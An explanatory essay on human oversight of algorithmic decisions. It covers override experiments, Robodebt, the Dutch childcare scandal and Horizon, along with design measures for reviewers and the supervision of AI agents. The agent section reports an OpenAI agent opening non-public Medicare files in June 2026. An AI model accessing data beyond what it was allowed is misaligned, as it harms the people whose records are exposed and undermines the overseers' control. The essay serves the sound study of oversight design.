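Most professionals would have earned more by always following either system than they did by choosing for themselves. One reason may be that they knew nothing about the applicants that the AI didn't. The researchers deliberately gave both the same information, and the professionals never met the applicants. When they overrode the AI, they were only weighing the same facts differently, and on average they did so less well. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were better than AI at assessing a person's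 particular situation. That may be true at work, but the experiment gave them no chance to do it.

The experiment also shows that an override can be right by one standard and wrong by another. In the researchers' tests, the discriminatory systems predicted applicants' performance correctly about 91% or 92% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants for testing. But if using gender improves predictions, a manager who refuses to let it count will sometimes choose the less productive applicant. Her override makes the decision less accurate, although she may have done exactly what an overseer is supposed to do under the law. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they would put their company's interests ahead of fairness if the two conflicted.

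### Judges and risk scores

Judges have more opportunity to learn something a score leaves out, because they see the defendant and hear from lawyers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain someone before trial. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random ones.

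The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The evidence on what set them apart is only suggestive, but they seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Extra information is therefore not enough, because a judge who learns a shocking but unusual detail that the algorithm lacks may predict less accurately as a result.

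These estimates are harder to make than the comparisons of scans. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, so the researchers inferred it by comparing more lenient judges with stricter ones who handled similar defendants. The exact percentages depend on how accurate that inference is.

Judges may also override a score for reasons other than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia courts that gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but neither reoffending nor imprisonment fell detectably. One reason was that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk because of their age. If the only aim was to predict reoffending, many of these overrides were probably mistakes. But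 a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because he is young.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The main evidence that people can override selectively in ordinary work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and a tool gives them a risk score for each case. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores the screeners saw with those the tool should have displayed.

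Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This difference is better evidence of good oversight than a high override rate, because screeners who simply distrusted the tool would have rejected correct scores as often as wrong ones. Their overrides could raise accuracy if the difference was large enough, and it would need to be larger if wrong scores were rare.

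Unlike the participants in the hiring and lending experiment, the screeners had information that had not passed through the faulty calculation and could expose the kind of errors it made. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. If a fault makes the tool overlook a family's history with child services, a screener who reads that history has good reason to think the score is too low.

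However, the researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, not if it misjudged the danger to the child. A correctly calculated score can still badly misjudge that danger, and a screener who departs from a faulty score can still make the wrong decision. The study shows that screeners resisted some errors, but not that their overrides made children safer.

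Screeners might also be worse at catching errors built into a model. If a benefits office's software misreads a claimant's payslip, a caseworker who opens the file can see that the figures don't match. But if the software, like the fraud detector described earlier, flags an honest claimant for moving house often, her file will only show that she moved often. To have a good reason to override the flag, the caseworker would need information from outside the file, such as a landlord's confirmation that the claimant moved because the building was sold.

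## What happens when reviewers lack time, information or authority

A reviewer can have good evidence that an output is wrong and still be unable to stop it. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia's Department of Human Services, began telling her supervisor that a new system was charging people for debts they did not owe. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her as writing, "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists." The system ran for more than three years after that. Taylor was right, but she had no authority over the system, and the people who did either lacked her information or did not act on it.

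### Robodebt

The scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who were overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

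Suppose a woman is out of work and on benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then finds a job and earns A$1,000 in each of the other 13. The software spreads her annual income of A$13,000 evenly, at A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she truthfully reported no income. If A$500 is enough to reduce the benefit, she will appear to owe money for half the year.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it used the comparison only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine. The officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, ask the recipient's employers for details. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, quotes this account from the overview of a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. Under Robodebt, the department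 treated the tax figure as proof of income unless the recipient could disprove it. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The government's expected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients were left to check the department's figures, which was hard because they had to document earnings from as long as five years before, and the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years earlier. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

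Even when a recipient reached a staff member, that person might not have been able to help. barnoldlaw (2022) quotes an Australian report that uses the experience of a client with a brain injury to show that employees of Services Australia, the department's successor, could not override automated processes.

### Why warnings did not stop Robodebt

Several people and bodies outside the compliance branch could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful, but they had no authority to decide. Cabinet ministers could have refused the proposal, but the version they approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and included a claim that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a general manager at Human Services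 had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Ombudsman could request documents, publish findings and refer a legal question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Social Services first supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and wrongly said that the scheme had changed since then. The anti-corruption commission found that a deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

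The Ombudsman's staff still had doubts, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023), and a former ombudsman later conceded that he should have referred the department to the tribunal. But the Ombudsman's April 2017 report, to which Human Services staff contributed heavily, concluded that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers then cited it as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The inquiry did more harm than having no inquiry at all, because critics now had to argue against an independent watchdog as well as the department.

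The tribunal had the information and some authority. Its members set aside some debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' income. First-tier rulings were not public, so recipients with the same problem would not learn that others had won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that Services Australia bring such cases to senior officers' attention.

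Huq's worry that correcting errors one victim at a time may delay fixing the system was justified here, because a department that expects to lose has a reason to settle cases individually. When a woman brought the first of two court challenges in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Outside solicitors had already advised Social Services in a draft opinion in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it.

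The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer, advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

Deception explains only part of this. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found that four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Taylor's warnings could also have failed without anyone being deceived. In early 2017 the head of the department told staff that there had been no change in how it assessed income. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor wrote back that the head was being misled, then met senior officials, who assured Taylor that they were considering her suggestions. Taylor retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

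### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office, unlike Human Services, kept a person in the process. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the office used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. When the system flagged a parent, a civil servant had to review the file by hand. But the civil servant received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

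A reviewer who learns that a parent has claimed for more hours of childcare than the nursery recorded can settle the matter by comparing the two figures. If she has only a high score, she has to search the whole file. If she finds nothing wrong, she can't conclude that the flag was a mistake, because she may have missed whatever raised the score. She also can't tell whether the score was high for a reason that should be irrelevant, such as the parent's nationality.

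Some evidence from the same tax office indicates that this kind of information matters. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) examined two models that selected tax returns for checking. A fairly simple one for VAT refunds raised the share of selected returns that contained errors from 17% to 34%, which brought in about €60 million a year. The income tax model was less effective because it gave no concrete indication of where the errors were, so inspectors still had to go through the returns in detail. The taxes and the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

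The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that both models selected only returns on which people seemed to have paid too little. Even a conscientious inspector reviewing those returns would have had little chance of finding taxpayers who had paid too much.

The civil servants reviewing childcare benefits could not see who else the model had flagged. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for supervision as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

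Amnesty argues that the model's ability to learn from its own results made the problem worse. For example, suppose 10% of applications from each of two groups of parents contain an error, and the office checks 300 applications from the first group and 100 from the second. It will find about 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A system that learns from these totals instead of the error rate per check will treat the first group as three times as risky and send more of its applications to reviewers, who will then find more errors there.

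But the model only selected people for attention, and much of the harm came from what officials did next. "They were not automated decisions," one witness told a parliamentary inquiry, NL Times reported. In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of 230 families overnight because of "indications of fraud" and made them repay what they had received. Officials later admitted fraud was a factor in just 27 cases, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). The office also reclaimed a full year's payments over minor mistakes, a practice the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

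Giving reviewers the reasons for the scores would therefore have helped some parents more than others. A reviewer might have cleared a parent whose application was correct, but if she had found a small, real mistake, she would still have had to apply a very harsh rule. Only someone more senior could have changed that rule, and the National Ombudsman had published critical reports since 2010 with little effect. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* records the inquiry's 2024 conclusion that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

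### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the British case, people who could see that something was wrong went to prison. From 1999 the Post Office used accounting software called Horizon in its branches, many of which were run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions.

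A sub-postmaster could see that the cash in her branch didn't match the figure Horizon showed, but she couldn't inspect the software or the records of its faults, which the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held. Many sub-postmasters who rang the helpline remember being told that nobody else had this problem. The Post Office had far better information and the authority to stop prosecuting sub-postmasters, but it also had a strong interest in the figures being right, because if Horizon was unreliable, the accounts of thousands of branches were too.

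The courts were then the remaining check, but they presumed that computers work correctly. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal it, and since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that when a branch's records showed a shortfall, the court could accept from those records alone that the shortfall existed.

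A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was operating correctly by producing evidence that it may have been faulty. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was reliable. In principle the defendant doesn't need much evidence to rebut the presumption, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. But *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note, describes the challenge as frequently insurmountable when a large institution runs the system. The best evidence of a fault is usually in that institution's own records, and a defendant who doesn't know what went wrong will struggle to say which records she needs.

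Overcoming this obstacle took a group action by 555 sub-postmasters. Each had seen the problem in only one branch, but together they had enough money for lawyers and experts, and enough similar cases to make individual dishonesty an unlikely explanation. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

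The presumption sets how far a court should trust a program without measuring the program's reliability, so it is hard to reconcile with the advice to match trust to reliability. It does save time. The Ministry of Justice has pointed out that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer device was working, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports. That is a good reason to apply the presumption to phone records that nobody disputes, but a much weaker one when a program's figure is the main evidence that a crime took place at all, as in many Horizon cases.

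Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the ministry opened a 12-week call for evidence, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the ministry accepted that the scandal had proved the presumption flawed. The public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* later called for urgent reform. It is unclear what the ministry has decided since. The disputes have also spread to older software. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that in June 2026 campaigners were urging the Post Office to drop its objections to appeals by people convicted on the evidence of Capture, a program it used before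 Horizon.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash so that the passengers don't take the full force. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

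One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had been sent an electrical command to close. With more than 100 alarms going off and other instruments suggesting too much water, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

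The operators made the accident much worse, and many early accounts blamed them, but the information in front of them, including a misleading light, made their decision look reasonable. A presidential commission also criticised their training and the design of the control room. If investigators had blamed only operator error, the next crew could have faced the same light.

Sub-postmasters also fit Elish's description, although they only used Horizon and nobody had asked them to oversee it. The Post Office treated software faults as dishonesty by sub-postmasters, and the courts' presumption made that easier. Blame doesn't always fall on the people closest to the system, since the Robodebt investigators looked mainly at senior officials. But that scrutiny came only after a change of government and a royal commission, and until then recipients had to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

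These constraints don't excuse every operator. Someone who had enough time, the right information and the power to intervene, but approved an obviously wrong output without reading it, deserves some of the blame. But her signature looks the same as that of a colleague who had 30 seconds and no authority to refuse, so an investigator would have to find out what each could have known and done before blaming either of them.

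Elish's idea also suggests that adding a reviewer who takes the blame for errors gives the organisation less reason to pay for better software. Few organisations would put this reasoning in writing, and we don't know how common it is.

### Oversight that nobody hears about

Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and Horizon are famous because oversight failed for years. Before Robodebt, officers presumably looked into some apparent overpayments, found an innocent explanation and closed the file. There was no inquiry into those cases. The Dutch model for VAT refunds got one favourable audit and little attention. Anyone who judged human review by public inquiries alone would underestimate how often it works.

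Inquiries can show in detail how a warning was lost, but not how often reviewers with similar constraints catch mistakes in time. To estimate that, researchers would have to count the systems and decisions where nothing went wrong, or where someone quietly fixed a mistake. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators who know that a scheme failed will look for emails that predicted it, and officials also send worried emails about schemes that turn out well. The warnings about Robodebt were unusually specific and lawyers repeated them, so hindsight can't explain much of that case, but it may matter more where the early signs were vague.

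These cases also do not prove that better conditions for reviewers would have prevented the harm. Robodebt comes closest to a comparison, since the same department worked with the same kind of data before and after it removed the officers. But the department also changed who had the burden of proof and sent out far more notices. If it had brought back the officers and told them to treat averages as proof, they might have approved unlawful debts by hand. In the 2015 pilot and manual version of the scheme, staff handled the cases, and the department still relied on the tax figures when people did not respond.

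### Agents that take many steps

In all three scandals, people had months or years to intervene. Software agents may leave much less time. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. It chooses each action based partly on the results of earlier ones.

The most cautious way to oversee an agent is to approve every action before it happens. If a task takes 200 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, the overseer will spend 100 minutes on approvals, possibly longer than she would have needed to do the task herself. If she skips the approvals and each action has an independent one in 1,000 chance of doing damage, the task has an 18% chance of including at least one damaging action.

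Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from the actions in combination. For example, an agent in a benefits office might open a claimant's file, copy some details into a spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet to a contractor. The office's staff do each of these things every day, and the email breaches privacy only because of the details the agent copied earlier. To notice the breach, a reviewer asked to approve "send spreadsheet" has to remember what was copied or open the spreadsheet and check.

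Data from Anthropic suggest that as people gain experience with its programming agent, Claude Code, they become less likely to approve each action individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users.

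Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and such a shift would be a better sign than a rise in automatic approval alone. But the users who kept going for 750 sessions may always have been more comfortable with the agent, and they may have given it harder tasks that needed more correction. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions either group missed. Anthropic sells the agent, so independent data would be welcome.

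Anthropic has reported that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Like the benefits office's override rate, this figure is hard to interpret unless we know how many requests should have been approved. If nearly all were harmless, users might be approving too few.

Programmers' behavior depends on how much they can check. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99, found that they valued agents but kept control of how the software was designed and built. The developers knew they were being studied, so they may have shown or reported more care than usual. Programmers can also test an agent's work and restore an earlier version if it is bad. Many overseers lack these advantages; a caseworker, for example, can't unsend a letter telling someone that her benefit has stopped.

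Reviewing an agent's records afterwards takes less time, but the reviewer has to be able to change what happens next. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors spent three months reading conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check this feedback before letting it change what students saw, so it was used to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but their complaint resembles a much milder version of Taylor's, since they could report a problem but couldn't see whether anyone had fixed it.

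Delay matters more with agents because they can do a great deal before anyone reads the record. An agent that takes ten actions a minute will take 300 in half an hour. Some will be easy to undo, like a change to a draft. But if the agent has opened confidential files, the overseer can only prevent further access and tell the people who need to know, and both are more useful the sooner they happen.

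On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. Requiring a person to approve each step would have prevented the access only if that person had realised the files were not public. Faster review of the agent's activity could have shortened the first delay, but not the second, because OpenAI already knew by then. For the 84 days between the access and the notification, Australian officials had no reason to investigate unless they had noticed the access themselves.

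## How to design a review that catches errors

Colleen Taylor knew that Robodebt was raising false debts but had no power to stop it, so better information would not have helped her. Dutch civil servants reviewed parents' files without knowing why the software had flagged them. Even with more authority, they would not have known what to look for. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer can reliably reduce a system's risks only if she meets four conditions. The table lists design measures that help meet each condition.

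| Condition | What the overseer needs | Measures that mainly serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system's output or its effects | A working override, the right to hold or undo a decision, enough time to act |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose a remedy | Judging before seeing the output, confidence scores, explanations, selected cases, training on known failures, second readers |
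| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Limits on caseload, breaks, varied work |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | A clear role, feedback from planted errors, no conflicting targets |

On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An office that gives its reviewers all three can fairly hold them to account, so it avoids turning them into a moral crumple zone. But it still has to make sure they want to find errors.

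Causal power is the easiest condition to test. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override box would be a pseudo-option if the payment program ignored it. An office can check by overriding a few dummy claims and seeing whether the letters change. Overriding also has to be about as easy as agreeing. A reviewer who has to file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone because she doubts she could justify changing it. The office could ask for a one-line reason whether she agrees or overrides, though this would add some writing to every file.

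### Deciding before seeing the output

A judge who learns that software rates a defendant as high-risk before reading the case will tend to notice the facts that fit the rating. Asking people to decide before they see the output is meant to prevent this. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, a set of methods for making people think about a case themselves before settling on an answer. According to a summary by Sterz and colleagues, it partly countered anchoring, but people accepted the system less.

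Suppose a benefits office investigates whenever the caseworker's figure for a claimant's monthly income differs from the software's by more than £40. The software overstates one claimant's income by £60. A caseworker who hasn't seen the software's figure gets the income right, and the £60 gap triggers an investigation. If she sees the software's figure first and moves her own halfway towards it, the gap shrinks to £30 and nobody investigates.

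*First Impressions*, a 2026 experiment on shopping, compared people who read an AI summary before other users' reviews with people who read it afterwards. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. But a rating has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether either order led to better judgments.

An independent judgement is valuable partly because its errors can cancel out the software's. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which simulates several ways of combining a person with AI, states that any weighted average of two independent judgements will be more accurate on average than either alone. This is true if both are equally accurate and neither is biased. If one is much worse, giving it a large weight makes the average less accurate than the better judgement alone. A caseworker who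 makes up her own mind first still needs to know when to defer to the software.

### When the AI's diagnosis comes first

Some evidence favours the opposite order. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study in which ChatGPT made a diagnosis and doctors then gave a second opinion. Together they did better than either alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. Kahn doesn't name the study, and a randomised trial of the same question supported a more cautious conclusion.

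In the trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and criticise both. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis.

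| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing any AI output | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians clearly did better with AI than without it in either order, but the three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. Neither group did better than the AI alone.

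The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% when it had not. Because a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, the software should record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

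The trial measured the quality of final answers, not how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught. Because the AI scored higher than physicians working without it, a sequence that led them to follow it more would have raised their scores even if it made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Showing the AI's answer first may therefore suit tasks where the AI is much more accurate than the person, or where the main danger is overlooking a possibility, such as a rare disease. Having the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer suits a review meant to catch errors, particularly if the reviewer is about as accurate as the AI or has information the AI lacks.

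Deciding first also takes longer. Physicians who did so spent 688 seconds per case and the others spent 631, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The design of the tool may matter more than the order. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians used conventional resources with or without ordinary GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and attribute their larger gains to the customised system. That is plausible, but their physicians were also more used to AI. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared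 with 32% in the earlier trial.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 healthcare studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This supports having reviewers consider both judgements at the end, whichever came first.

### Confidence scores and explanations

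A confidence score for each case can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, citations and confidence statements together roughly halved the share of answers that a person would have to review. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and Sterz and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent.

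One reason may be that the scores are sometimes uninformative. Software that reports 90% confidence in every file doesn't help a reviewer choose which ones to check, even if it is right 90% of the time. Before relying on the scores, an office should have people re-examine a sample of files at each level of confidence and count the errors. If high-scoring files contain almost as many errors as low-scoring ones, the scores will only mislead reviewers.

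Explanations can help a reviewer find an error, but they can also make her more confident without good reason. Longer explanations had this effect in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that an overseer will understand a system or intervene reliably.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which clinicians regarded explanations as essential for sustaining trust, especially when they disagreed with the AI. But if an explanation sustains trust in a wrong recommendation, it makes the review worse.

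The most useful explanations are probably those a reviewer can quickly check against the evidence. A caseworker has nothing specific to check in "Income pattern inconsistent with eligibility", but if the explanation is "March income of £1,450, from the payslip on page 4", she can turn to that page and may find that the payslip belongs to someone else. An explanation is worth reading only if it helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from correct ones. An office can test this by attaching the explanation to outputs it knows are wrong and outputs it knows are correct, then counting how many of each its reviewers change.

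### Sending people only some of the cases

If software handles the easy files, reviewers have more time for the others, and errors are more common among the files they see. In the benefits office described earlier, the software is wrong on 1.45% of all files but on 10% of the unusual ones. Someone who reviews only unusual files will therefore come across errors about seven times as often as someone who reviews everything, which should make it easier to stay alert.

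In conformal prediction, the software proposes a set of answers instead of a single one. Its designers choose how often the set must contain the correct answer, for example 95% of the time. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report that for certain tasks, people working with the software made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set.

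However, with a 95% guarantee, one set in 20 will omit the correct answer. A reviewer who can choose only from that set cannot decide correctly, so she needs a "none of these" option. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble those the designers used to set it, so a change in benefit rules could invalidate it.

A review can also divide cases according to how confident the AI and the clinician are. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team worked on the X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI would read the cases on which it was confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. Confident radiologists would therefore not see advice that might make them less accurate. But the proposal relies on both the AI and the radiologist being less confident when they are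 likely to be wrong.

Under any such arrangement, errors the software is confident about go out without review. The office therefore has to check a random sample of the files it doesn't send to reviewers. Otherwise the office would never learn that the software had started making mistakes on files classed as easy.

### Planted errors and training on failures

An office rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss, because the missed ones look like correct outputs. It can find out by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. A benefits office could copy closed files whose correct answer it knows, attach a wrong output to each, and mix them in with the day's work. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

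Planting errors also means reviewers encounter errors more often, and it lets the office tell a reviewer straight away whether she was right. Immediate feedback, combined with payment, helped people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment. The office can also tie pay to planted errors without the cost rising as the software improves.

Reviewing the planted files takes time that could have gone to real claims, and the results depend on which errors the office plants. If it plants obvious errors, such as a missing digit, it will overestimate how well its reviewers catch subtle ones. It should base the planted errors on real ones found in appeals and audits. It should also tell reviewers that some files are tests, because a secret test discovered later could make them resent the work. Using copies of closed files avoids holding up a current claim to use it as a test.

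Reviewers can also study examples of the system's errors before they start. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that such training can help people spot these errors later, although it does not work consistently. Specific examples should help more than a general warning. A caseworker who has seen the software count a yearly bonus as monthly income knows what to look for on a payslip.

But she may then look only for that. Like the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla while searching for nodules, a caseworker searching for bonuses could miss a forged payslip. To find out whether training has narrowed reviewers' attention, the office can plant some errors that the training covered and some that it didn't. If reviewers improve on the first kind and get worse on the second, they need broader training. The training examples also go out of date whenever the supplier changes the software.

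### Limits on caseload and second readers

Severe time pressure can undermine both knowledge and power. A reviewer with a few seconds per file can't read the evidence, and she can't change a letter that goes out before she finishes reading. The experiments on time pressure described earlier gave mixed results and used short tasks, so an office can't use them to work out how many files a caseworker can handle in a day. It could instead vary the daily caseload from week to week and find the level at which reviewers start to miss more planted errors.

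A lower limit on files per day costs more. A caseworker who reviews 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, she can review only 18, and the office needs more than twice as many reviewers to cover the same files. Even without more reviewers, checking fewer files properly may catch more errors. If each file contains one error, and an 11-minute check catches 20% of errors while a 25-minute check catches 60%, she will catch 8 errors a day by reviewing 40 files and nearly 11 by reviewing 18.

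A second person who reads each file can catch errors that the first reader missed. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. The gain will be smaller if they tend to miss the same errors or rely on each other. In Skitka's simulator, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone.

Second readers are most likely to help if they don't know what the caseworker decided. Most files don't need a second reading, so the office can save money by sending second readers only the files on which the caseworker and the software disagree. But if only overrides get a second reading, a caseworker may avoid overriding the software so that nobody questions her work. The office should therefore also send second readers some files on which the caseworker and the software agreed.

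### What reviewing is like as a job

People may not do the job they have been given, even with enough time and information. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

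Some participants later changed their approach. A few looked at extreme cases, such as answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to be less accurate. One concentrated on students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying than others in the same group did. Others suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun, which could keep reviewers motivated but would leave the difficult answers unchecked.

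The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people. When they designed interfaces on paper, two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because it would have encouraged people to go through every test. One participant wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident in, "where they need me most". Some wanted a humanlike AI colleague, including one that looked like a penguin, though Faas and colleagues caution that this might bias reviewers.

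The researchers developed 12 design considerations from these workshops and a psychological model of good work. According to the model, work should be stimulating, let people develop mastery, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. None of the workshops tested whether the resulting designs help people catch more errors.

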